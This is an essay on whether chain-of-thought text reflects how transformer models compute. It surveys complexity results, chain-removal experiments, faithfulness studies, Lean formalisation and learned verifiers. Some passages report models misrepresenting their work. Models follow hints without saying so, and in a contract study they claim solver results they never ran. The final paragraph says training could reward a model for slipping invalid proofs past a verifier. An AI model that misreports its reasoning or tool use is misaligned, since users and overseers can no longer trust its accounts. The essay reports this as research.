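Plausibility swayed models much less when they wrote a chain of thought before judging a syllogism than when they answered at once. The writing may have helped because each line followed from earlier lines and the verdict followed from the last, or it may have helped in some other way and only resembled an argument.

### One pass and many

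Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so the model can't do more steps in sequence within a pass. Writing out a chain of thought allows more sequential steps, because each new pass can use the results the model has already written.

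Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 conditionals, such as "If the dax is blick, the wug is torp" and "If the wug is torp, the mip is gax", which form a single chain but appear in random order. The prompt also says that the dax is blick and asks for the statement at the end of the chain. A model that writes out its reasoning can put one consequence on each line. For each line, it only has to find the conditional whose if-part matches the previous line, which is about as hard on line 900 as on line 2.

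A model that answers immediately has to follow a chain of conditionals inside its layers. One layer could combine every adjacent pair at once, turning "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". The next layer could combine the results, doubling the number of steps each conditional spans. But the number of layers is fixed, so this method cannot handle chains beyond a certain length.

A cleverer method probably could not work at every length, according to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. If the precision of a transformer's numbers grows slowly with the length of the input, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays the same however long the input is, and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. The circuits may use AND, OR and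 NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with very little memory |
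| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

These results also cover harder versions of the example. If one statement can lead to several others, the model has to search a branching network, which it can do in a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length. If a conditional can have several conditions joined by "and", a polynomial number of steps is enough.

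*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers with fixed-precision numbers. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate for use in later steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that, with no limit on the length of the chain, transformers can simulate any computer program by writing down the state of the computer as they go.

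### The assumption behind the limits

The claim that a single pass can't do these things depends on an unproved assumption, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the two classes were equal, circuits of fixed depth could do some of the step-by-step tasks that seem to need a chain. Following implications through a branching network, or with several conditions at once, is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, so the same assumption implies that a single pass can't do it.

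AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so the assumption needs checking. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) listed it as open in September. On 10 November, Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026) wrote in *Applicative theories can count* that nobody knew whether NC¹ differs from the counting hierarchy, a class that seems far larger. Theorists already know that TC⁰ differs from the counting hierarchy, at least for the standard versions of these classes, so a proof that TC⁰ = NC¹ would have answered their question. On 25 November, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026)
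reviewed that week's breakthroughs in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, including the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, and this question wasn't among them. The assumption therefore appears to be neither proved nor refuted, though it may be settled soon at this pace.

One limit on single-pass answers doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. Li and colleagues showed that in a single pass, a fixed-precision transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Mathematicians proved long ago that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long input has an odd or even number of 1s. A sentence like "It is false that it is true that it is false that the wug is torp" poses the same problem when it is extended to thousands of words, with "true" and "false" in any order. It denies that the wug is torp exactly when "false" occurs an odd number of times. A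 fixed-precision transformer that answers immediately will fail on such sentences once they are long enough, but one that writes a running tally doesn't have to.

All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. They don't establish how many steps of inference a particular commercial model can follow in one pass, and many everyday arguments have only two or three. A theorem that transformers can do something proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

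### Taking the chain away

He and colleagues turned the theory into a test for any trained transformer. They let the model write its chain, replace the chain with something that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a copy of the question, and ask for the answer. The model then has only a fixed number of passes to use the question, so its accuracy can't exceed the best a constant-depth circuit could achieve. They call this maximum the task's ceiling.

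Their main task is like tracking five cups on a table. Each move rearranges the cups in one of 60 ways, and after a list of moves the model has to name the overall rearrangement. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the model can do no better on long lists than guessing, which succeeds 1.67% of the time.

Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every move were always right on lists of up to 128 moves. When He and colleagues replaced the written arrangements with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models trained without a chain of thought could follow only about the first 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

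They also gave the task in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The prompt listed the result of every possible rotation from every possible orientation of an object, so each step applied a stated conditional of the form "if the object is in this orientation and that rotation comes next, it ends up in this other orientation." With its chain, Qwen3-32B got 62% of four-step problems and 29% of eight-step problems right. With filler or no chain, no model got more than 3% right. This is strong evidence that the models needed the content of their chains. But even with their chains the models were unreliable, and none got more than 7.5% right beyond eight steps.

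Removing the chain also lowered accuracy on competition mathematics, by 52 to 60 percentage points for four open reasoning models on a set of 500 problems and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students. But nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, and a finished chain usually states the answer somewhere. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of each AIME chain, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems right, and 38% of those halves already contained the correct answer. The results show that the models work out their answers while writing, but they are much weaker evidence about which of the written lines contributed.

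### What training asks of the text

The cup experiments also show that training doesn't always teach a transformer to do what it could. Some models were trained to record the arrangement only after every few moves, and all of them stayed at chance. Yet four layers are enough to combine two moves, since models without a chain could follow about 30. On an easier version of the task, a single pass could in theory always give the right answer, but models without a chain reached only 25% accuracy.

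Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can still produce a chain of thought that the model relies on, if the task needs one. He and colleagues trained models this way on the cup task, and the models got 71% to 80% right with their chains and under 2% without them. But the reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that he doubts such training encourages models to describe their own reasoning accurately.

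A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. One common test adds a hint to the question, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", and checks whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), hints mostly led a model to write chains in which no single step made much difference to the outcome. The hint, rather than the chain, seems to have determined the answer.

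Without a hint, the chain usually matters more. The same paper examined how models arrive at wrong answers by rerunning them from successive points in a response. Only 1% to 3% of the wrong responses from ordinary models, and 12.4% of those from a reasoning model, were bound to be wrong from the start. In the other cases, the model could still have reached the right answer when it began to write, so what it wrote contributed to the error.

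The wording can still mislead readers about which moments matter. Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and change their approach, which looks like insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found such changes in about 6% of more than a million chains from small models, and the changes seldom improved accuracy. But when the researchers told a model to reconsider when it was uncertain, its accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems rose by 8.4 percentage points. This suggests that the words could help, but that the models didn't use them at the right moments without prompting.

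### Steps that seem to do nothing

The most striking evidence against taking chains at face value comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They estimated the effect of each step by slightly changing its numbers and seeing how much the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is needed, and once with the earlier steps altered too, which tests whether it can lead to the answer without their support. The score is the average size of the two changes:

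score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

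These figures probably overstate how much of the text goes unused, because the method makes the model answer immediately after the step being tested. In the cup task, a model stopped after move 3 of 100 can only guess, whether or not its record of move 3 is correct. The step would score about 0 even though every later line depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher, which fits this explanation.

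They also removed steps from finished chains. Removing the lowest-scoring half left accuracy mostly unchanged, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This test has a similar weakness. Anyone who has the line "7 × 2 = 14" no longer needs the line "3 + 4 = 7", but whoever wrote "7 × 2 = 14" may have needed it to get the 7.

Their training experiment avoids this problem because the model had to write new chains. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, a reduction of a third (the paper reports it as 66%), and still got 88% right. So a good part of what the model used to write was unnecessary. The remaining lines may still have contributed to the answer, as they do in people's rough work, which also contains repetition and needless checks.

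Other interventions changed the answer as the text would suggest. In one example, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place, and the model used the check to recover the right answer. In another, it didn't use an equally correct check and got the answer wrong. Steering the model's activations at a step could make it use a check, or follow an error, that would otherwise have had no effect. So only some of the written lines take part in the computation, and readers can't tell which ones from the text.

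A stricter test would change one arrangement halfway through a model's written record of the cups. If the model uses its record, it should finish with the arrangement that follows from the altered line. A wrong answer alone would show that the line affects the answer, but not that the model reasons from the line's content.

### Dots and wrong traces

If the inference depends on the words in a chain of thought, meaningless symbols shouldn't be able to replace them. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked as well as a readable chain. Merrill, who co-wrote the study and was one of the researchers behind the table of written steps above, says nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

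The two results are compatible. He and colleagues explain that each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can do more in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't pass a result from one step to the next. They can replace a chain of thought only on problems that parallel computation can solve. The cup task isn't one of these, and models given filler scored at chance on it.

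A 2025 experiment from the lab of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is harder to dismiss. His group trained a model on wrong or irrelevant reasoning traces, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task than a model trained on correct ones. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct solution.

The experiment is good evidence that a trace's usefulness need not come from its ordinary meaning, but it leaves open how the model did the computation. The task may have been easy enough to solve in one pass, in which case the trace hardly mattered. Or the model may have used the trace as a private code, since it wrote each token in response to the problem and could read those tokens back. The transformer in the expressivity proofs needs somewhere to store intermediate results, but the symbols it uses don't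 have to have their ordinary meaning.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis would explain many of these findings. He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training text, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain fills the context with text that makes a good continuation more likely, much as someone might mumble to jog their memory, and doesn't record a train of thought. Related words may help, but so might dots or fragments of another language.

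He also uses it to explain why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming. In these fields a program can check answers, so developers can generate huge numbers of rewarded examples. The model learns what successful steps look like and combines similar ones into a plausible result, without necessarily learning the general method. He calls the limit of this ability the "inference horizon". Newer models seem to have extended it, though unevenly.

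Retrieval and inference are compatible, however. Every line in a logician's derivation is an instance of a familiar rule. Small transformers that followed 128 moves of the cups can't have stored the answers, because there are 60^128 possible lists of moves. They could have learned the result of each move from each arrangement, which takes only 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, and looked up one entry per line. That is retrieval, but the lines also form a valid derivation, because each look-up is exact and depends on the line before.

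The word "approximate" matters in the hypothesis because a step that usually comes next in similar problems may not follow in this one, for example if a condition is missing. If models choose steps by resemblance, they should do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail as problems become less familiar, even when the same rules apply.

### Unfamiliar problems and long ones

Another team at Arizona State tested that prediction, in experiments described in The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. They trained a model from scratch on simple operations, such as moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet or turning APPLE into EAPPL. When they changed the operation, the length of the words or the format of the input, the model quickly failed, and the researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage". After training on four-letter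 words, for example, the model sometimes added or removed letters on three- and five-letter ones to keep to the usual number of steps.

A model trained on only one operation can't be expected to know another, so that part of the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning. The failures on different lengths are more informative because the rule stays the same. But that model was trained only on these exercises, so its failures may not carry over to a model trained on a large part of the internet, which contains words and lists of many lengths.

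The team also gave an example from a commercial system, Google's Gemini. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, Gemini correctly worked out that 1776 was one, then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. This contradicted the reasoning directly above it, so the chain can't have determined the answer. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question, GPT-5 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly, but showed no chain of thought.

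Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which drew far more attention, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper reported that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain size, although the rules hadn't changed.

Some collapse is to be expected from any system that makes occasional slips. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is as follows:

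| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model could therefore use the right method throughout and still appear to stop using it between 8 and 12 disks. But slips don't explain why reasoning models wrote less as the problems got longer in the 2025 grammar experiments.

The Decoder reports that critics found Apple's conclusion too simple and pointed out that models can sometimes solve such problems by writing code or using other tools. This is a fair reply to the claim that models can't solve the puzzles at all, but a weaker defence of the chain of thought, because a program then carries out the steps that the chain was supposed to.

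Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. OpenAI makes those models, and he gave no new measurements, though he said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. If he is right, the collapse was a fault of particular models rather than of written reasoning in general. Repeating the puzzles on current models, without tools, would test his claim.

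### A proof that wasn't there to retrieve

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model succeeded in a single attempt. Bubeck says it reasoned on its own, without a proof checker such as Lean to verify its steps along the way.

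The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only retrieve what they have seen. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the training text contained no solution. The model may well have retrieved the individual techniques, as human mathematicians do, but it had to combine them so that every step was valid. On ordinary tests a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found on a set of visual puzzles. A proof leaves much less room for shortcuts because the answer consists of the steps.

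It is poor evidence about faithfulness, though. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought, but the company published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw chains of thought private. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't compare it with what the model wrote while producing it, let alone with what happened inside the model.

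### When the text and the computation differ

A chain of thought can be a good argument even if it doesn't accurately record how the model reached its conclusion. If each line follows from earlier lines, the premises entail the conclusion, even if the model arrived at the conclusion first and found the argument afterwards. Small steps make the argument easier to check. A learned verifier that reads a chain in a single pass is limited in the same way as any other single-pass computation, so He and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably judge a step that leaves out a long calculation.

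Conversely, a model can draw a valid inference but explain it incompletely. Suppose it follows three conditionals within its layers and answers correctly, then writes an explanation that mentions only two of them. The explanation is unfaithful, and its argument has a gap. But if changing any of the three premises would have changed the answer as the rules require, the model did draw the conclusion from all three.

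When He and colleagues removed the chains of thought, larger models solved more of the 500 mathematics problems than smaller ones did, and the largest solved 33%. This implies that any inference behind those answers took place in the models' internal computation rather than in readable text. The result is consistent with the limits on a single pass, since a model with many layers can perform several steps of reasoning in one pass.

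An unfaithful chain of thought is a reason to distrust the model's account of how it reached an answer, but it doesn't show that the model made no inference. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to change the premises, the written steps and the activations separately, and see which changes affect the answer.

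## What changes when a model can run code or call a proof checker

A model that has to say immediately whether 1,003 is prime can do little better than guess. If it can run code, it can write a short program that divides 1,003 by every whole number from 2 to 31, and running it will show that 1,003 is divisible by 17. The model still writes the program by likelihood, one token at a time, but the division happens outside the model. The result is then added to the text the model uses to predict the next tokens.

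Running code or calling a proof checker helps only with conditions that a program can settle. No calculation will show whether a user of a hospital's AI assistant is a doctor, though a search of the staff register might. The model also has to act on the result, and it may not, since some models have identified a request as impossible and complied anyway.

### Proposing and checking

Lean is a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A model and Lean can work in a loop. Suppose a user asks for a proof that subtracting a number and then adding it back changes nothing:

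1. The model proposes that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. As its proof, it cites a theorem in Lean's library called Nat.sub_add_cancel.
2. Lean rejects the proof. The library theorem has a condition, b ≤ a, and the model hasn't shown that it holds.
3. The model reads the error message and tries a = 2 and b = 5. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0. Adding 5 gives 5 instead of 2, so the proposed statement is false.
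4. The model adds the condition, under the name h, and passes it to the library theorem:

```
theorem cancel (a b : Nat) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

Lean accepts this version. The first version was probably the likelier text, because algebra books state the rule without any condition. A model without Lean might have given that first version with a convincing explanation. When Lean checks the model's proofs, the model can still write the unconditional statement any number of times, but Lean will never accept a proof of it.

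### What an accepted proof guarantees

Once Lean accepts a proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, unless Lean's kernel has a fault. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports one such fault in 2026. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to find and fix more bugs in Lean, but he worries more that someone will translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one intended. For the same reason, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes all the proofs.

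Xena gives an example of a natural-looking but false way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it will fail.

An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because no number meets both conditions and so the claim has no counterexamples.

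The premises can also include something that the proof checker hasn't verified. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how a company's system took a ChatGPT paper with a counterexample to a claim of Erdős and translated it into Lean. Lean verified only that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. The proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages and wasn't part of the Lean proof. Mathematicians have long accepted the theorem, so there was little reason to doubt the counterexample.

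Readers can also be wrong about which result the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI described the files only as code that goes with the papers and never claimed that they all proved the main theorems.

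Even if the main theorem is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, examines OpenAI's proof that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity in finite time, and finds that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on derivatives than the written proof does. A lemma with stronger conditions covers fewer functions, so Lean has checked a weaker lemma than the written one. The weaker lemma can be enough to prove the final theorem, but the written lemma remains unchecked. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a related problem with using Lean to grade individual steps of a written proof. A strong prover may prove the result by a different route and miss a mistake in the step it was supposed to test.

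### Two machine-checked results

Two results from October 2026 illustrate these distinctions. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of clauses, each with at most three terms. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. OpenAI's model refuted it by finding a faster algorithm. According to Aaronson, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is less than 2^(cn) for any fixed c greater than 0 once n is large enough.

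In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the paper. The Lean theorem gives a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem, but the limit is still below exponential, which is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Szeider also calculated that the algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so the result matters for theory but won't speed up any real computation. Fortnow called its announcement the week's big news in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), a post on his and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*.

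Many published theorems have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". Their proofs are still valid, but the hypothesis is false, so they don't show that the problems are hard. Experts had found the hypothesis plausible enough to build on for years, but that made no difference to whether Lean accepted the refutation.

The second result is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses.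 Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, and Bernstein notes in *Proof errors* that the company gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims.

The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a different route around the faulty argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. So the experts had been right about the conclusion for decades, even though one of the arguments for it was invalid. As in Makinson's preface, each article was probably reliable, but a collection of 500 was almost certain to contain mistakes.

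The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups known as sporadic groups. Xena reports that nobody claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that leave a group out, but less so for mistakes that only add extra groups, because the theorem would still be true, though weaker.

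### Who did the reasoning

Lean checked every step of these proofs, so their logical correctness may be due to Lean rather than the model. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that current models work partly because ordinary software often guides and verifies their outputs. He had earlier proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs test them. Any problems the programs find are added to the prompt, and the model tries again until a plan passes. The tests alone guarantee that the plan works, so the model only has to generate guesses.

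A loop that generates proofs and tests each one with a proof checker can be very dependable even if the model inside it is nearly always wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a valid proof. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%.

A proof checker verifies steps but doesn't choose them. Imagine a proof with 100 steps in which Lean's rules allow ten different moves at each point. Lean would accept any of the ten without indicating which ones lead towards the theorem. There would be 10^100 possible sequences, and even if a billion billion of them reached the theorem, the chance of hitting one at random would be 1 in 10^82. A model that finds such a proof must therefore be proposing useful steps far more often than chance would, and anyone who calls its proposals guesses still has to explain why they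 are so good.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives some idea of how directed the search can be. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days. The final proof used 29,500 of them, or 97%, although Lean would also have accepted true but irrelevant theorems. Anthropic says people sometimes gave their views on priorities, but the only mathematics or code they contributed was one line of Lean stating the theorem to be proved. The agents also checked one another's statements, which Lean's kernel couldn't do for them.

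The 97% doesn't count failed attempts, though, and mathematicians had published a proof of the theorem decades earlier, so the agents didn't have to discover the main ideas. Agents still have a lot to do when they work from a written proof. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gave agents the informal proofs of 341 results from 24 advanced sources, along with formal statements that mathematicians had written and audited. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether the agent could build the missing definitions and intermediate lemmas. The agent has to come up with good definitions itself, since Lean can only reject badly formed ones.

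The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalising and verifying the argument took a further 17 hours. This suggests that the model found the argument before Lean checked it, in which case Lean's verdicts can't have guided the original search. Bubeck answers the idea that models need a checker by saying that people don't use Lean when they reason.

The model finds the proof and Lean's kernel accepts it only if it is valid, so credit for finding a proof and credit for its validity can go to different parts of the system. To find valid proofs as often as it does, the model must respond to something that correlates with validity. An accepted proof doesn't show whether the model's internal computation does this by applying rules or by very good retrieval.

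### Contracts and a solver

Unlike mathematicians, people who draft contracts often leave their terms undefined. *Know Your Limits*, by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, examines what happens when models translate legal text into logic. The study used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. To test whether a clause entails a claim, Z3 searches for a counterexample, in which the clause is true and the claim is false.

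One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Does it follow that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement? Most readers would probably say yes. In simplified logical form, the two sentences are:

- Clause: for every purpose, if the recipient may use the information for it, the owner disclosed the information for it.
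- Claim: for every purpose, if the recipient may use the information for it, the agreement states it.

Suppose an agreement lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the owner disclosed it, and a model's likely answer is that the recipient may therefore use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. A solver can find a counterexample in which the owner e-mails the information to the recipient for market research, which the agreement never mentions. The recipient may then use the information for a purpose outside the agreement, so the claim doesn't follow. It would follow if the agreement stated every purpose for which the owner discloses information. The counterexample shows that the likely answer relied on this unstated condition.

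Such gaps are common in the data. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by the strict definition of entailment, they changed 71 from "entailment" to "neutral", meaning that the clause settles nothing either way, and only 14 in the opposite direction. They then tested five models on an enlarged set of 610 examples. The models answered directly, translated the text into formulas and judged those themselves, or translated it and left the verdict to Z3:

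| Model | Direct answer | Model judges the formulas | Z3 judges the formulas | Unusable code for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always giving the most common label would have scored 48%, so for three of the models, using the solver was no better than ignoring the contract. The errors came from unusable code and faulty translation rather than from Z3's reasoning. Unusable code accounted for over two fifths of DeepSeek's errors. In one translation error, the clause required each party to return all materials on request, and the model added rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the agreement, so Z3 reasoned correctly from premises that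 weren't in the clause.

In the middle condition, the prompt told the models to reach their verdict by running the solver, but they often ran nothing and reported a result that differed from the one Z3 actually gave. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and it defeats the purpose of having a tool. It was one of the more common failures, with a frequency ranging from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding unusable code. Overlooking a constraint implicit in the formulas was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

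Models that judged the formulas themselves usually scored higher than Z3. A model that has read the clause may give the right label even when its formulas are wrong, but then the formulas don't support the answer. The comparison is least certain for Claude, because the paper's breakdown of its errors with Z3 adds up to only 12%, while an accuracy of 74.5% implies an error rate of 25.5%. The study does establish that an answer with formulas attached deserves no extra trust unless someone can confirm that the solver ran. Software around the model can make this possible by running Z3 itself and showing the user its output.

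Wang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for solvers. When a claim doesn't follow, a solver can find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it follow, and a lawyer can decide whether to accept them. For the clause about purposes, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement lists every purpose of disclosure.

### Verifiers that return a probability

Much reasoning is too vague or too dependent on background knowledge to translate into formulas. Developers can instead have a learned verifier estimate the probability that each step is correct.

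*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method for handling errors that carry over from one step to the next. In the paper's example, a problem gives the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, makes an arithmetic mistake to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The last step follows from the one before, so a verifier that looks at the whole chain may approve that step.

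ARES avoids this by controlling which earlier steps count as premises. A language model estimates the probability that the current premises entail the next step. ARES then adds that step to the premises with the same probability, and otherwise leaves it out. It repeats this for the whole chain many times, and a step's score is its average estimate over the runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the miscopied equation gets an estimate of 0.1. The second step gets 0.2 when the first is among the premises and 0 otherwise, so its score is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The conclusion gets 0.95 when the second step is among the premises and 0.05 when it isn't. Its score is

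0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068,

compared with the 0.95 it would get from a verifier that took the second step for granted.

You et al. also prove that for a chain with m derived steps, if the number of runs is at least ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²), then with probability at least 1 − δ every score is within ε of the value that unlimited runs would give. For ten steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes 300 runs. But this guarantee covers only error from the randomness of the runs. If the language model gives an invalid step an estimate of 0.9 every time, more runs will make the ARES score more precise but still wrong.

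Across four benchmarks, ARES had an average F1 score of 72.1%, which was 8.2 points better than earlier methods. F1 combines the share of real errors that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On very long artificial chains, ARES reached 90.3%, an improvement of 27.6 points. On PRMBench, however, ARES scored 63.6% with Qwen3-4B, while asking the same model to judge the whole chain scored 67.5%. The results also depend heavily on which model supplies the estimates. On DeltaBench, ARES scored 70.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 49.8% with Qwen3-4B.

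Those estimates measure something looser than entailment. You et al. give the example of a woman who puts on running shoes and stretches by the pavement as the sun sets, which might give a probability of 0.85 that she is going for an evening run. That is a sensible estimate based on what people usually do, but the premises don't rule out that she is a morning person stretching after a bad day. Other learned verifiers, such as ReProbe, estimate whether a step is correct from the model's internal activations instead of its text. They can use information that the text leaves out, but they still produce a probability, and someone has to measure their error rate on similar problems.

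That error rate matters most when a model makes many attempts and keeps the ones the verifier accepts. Suppose the model that writes one valid proof in 1,000 attempts is paired with a learned verifier that accepts every valid proof but also 1% of invalid ones. Of 1,000 attempts, the verifier will accept the valid proof and about ten invalid ones, so an accepted proof has only about a 9% chance of being valid. More attempts don't improve that figure, and they give the model more chances to find the kinds of mistakes the verifier tends to miss, especially if training rewards the model for getting past it. A proof checker would accept only the valid proof from the same 1,000 attempts.
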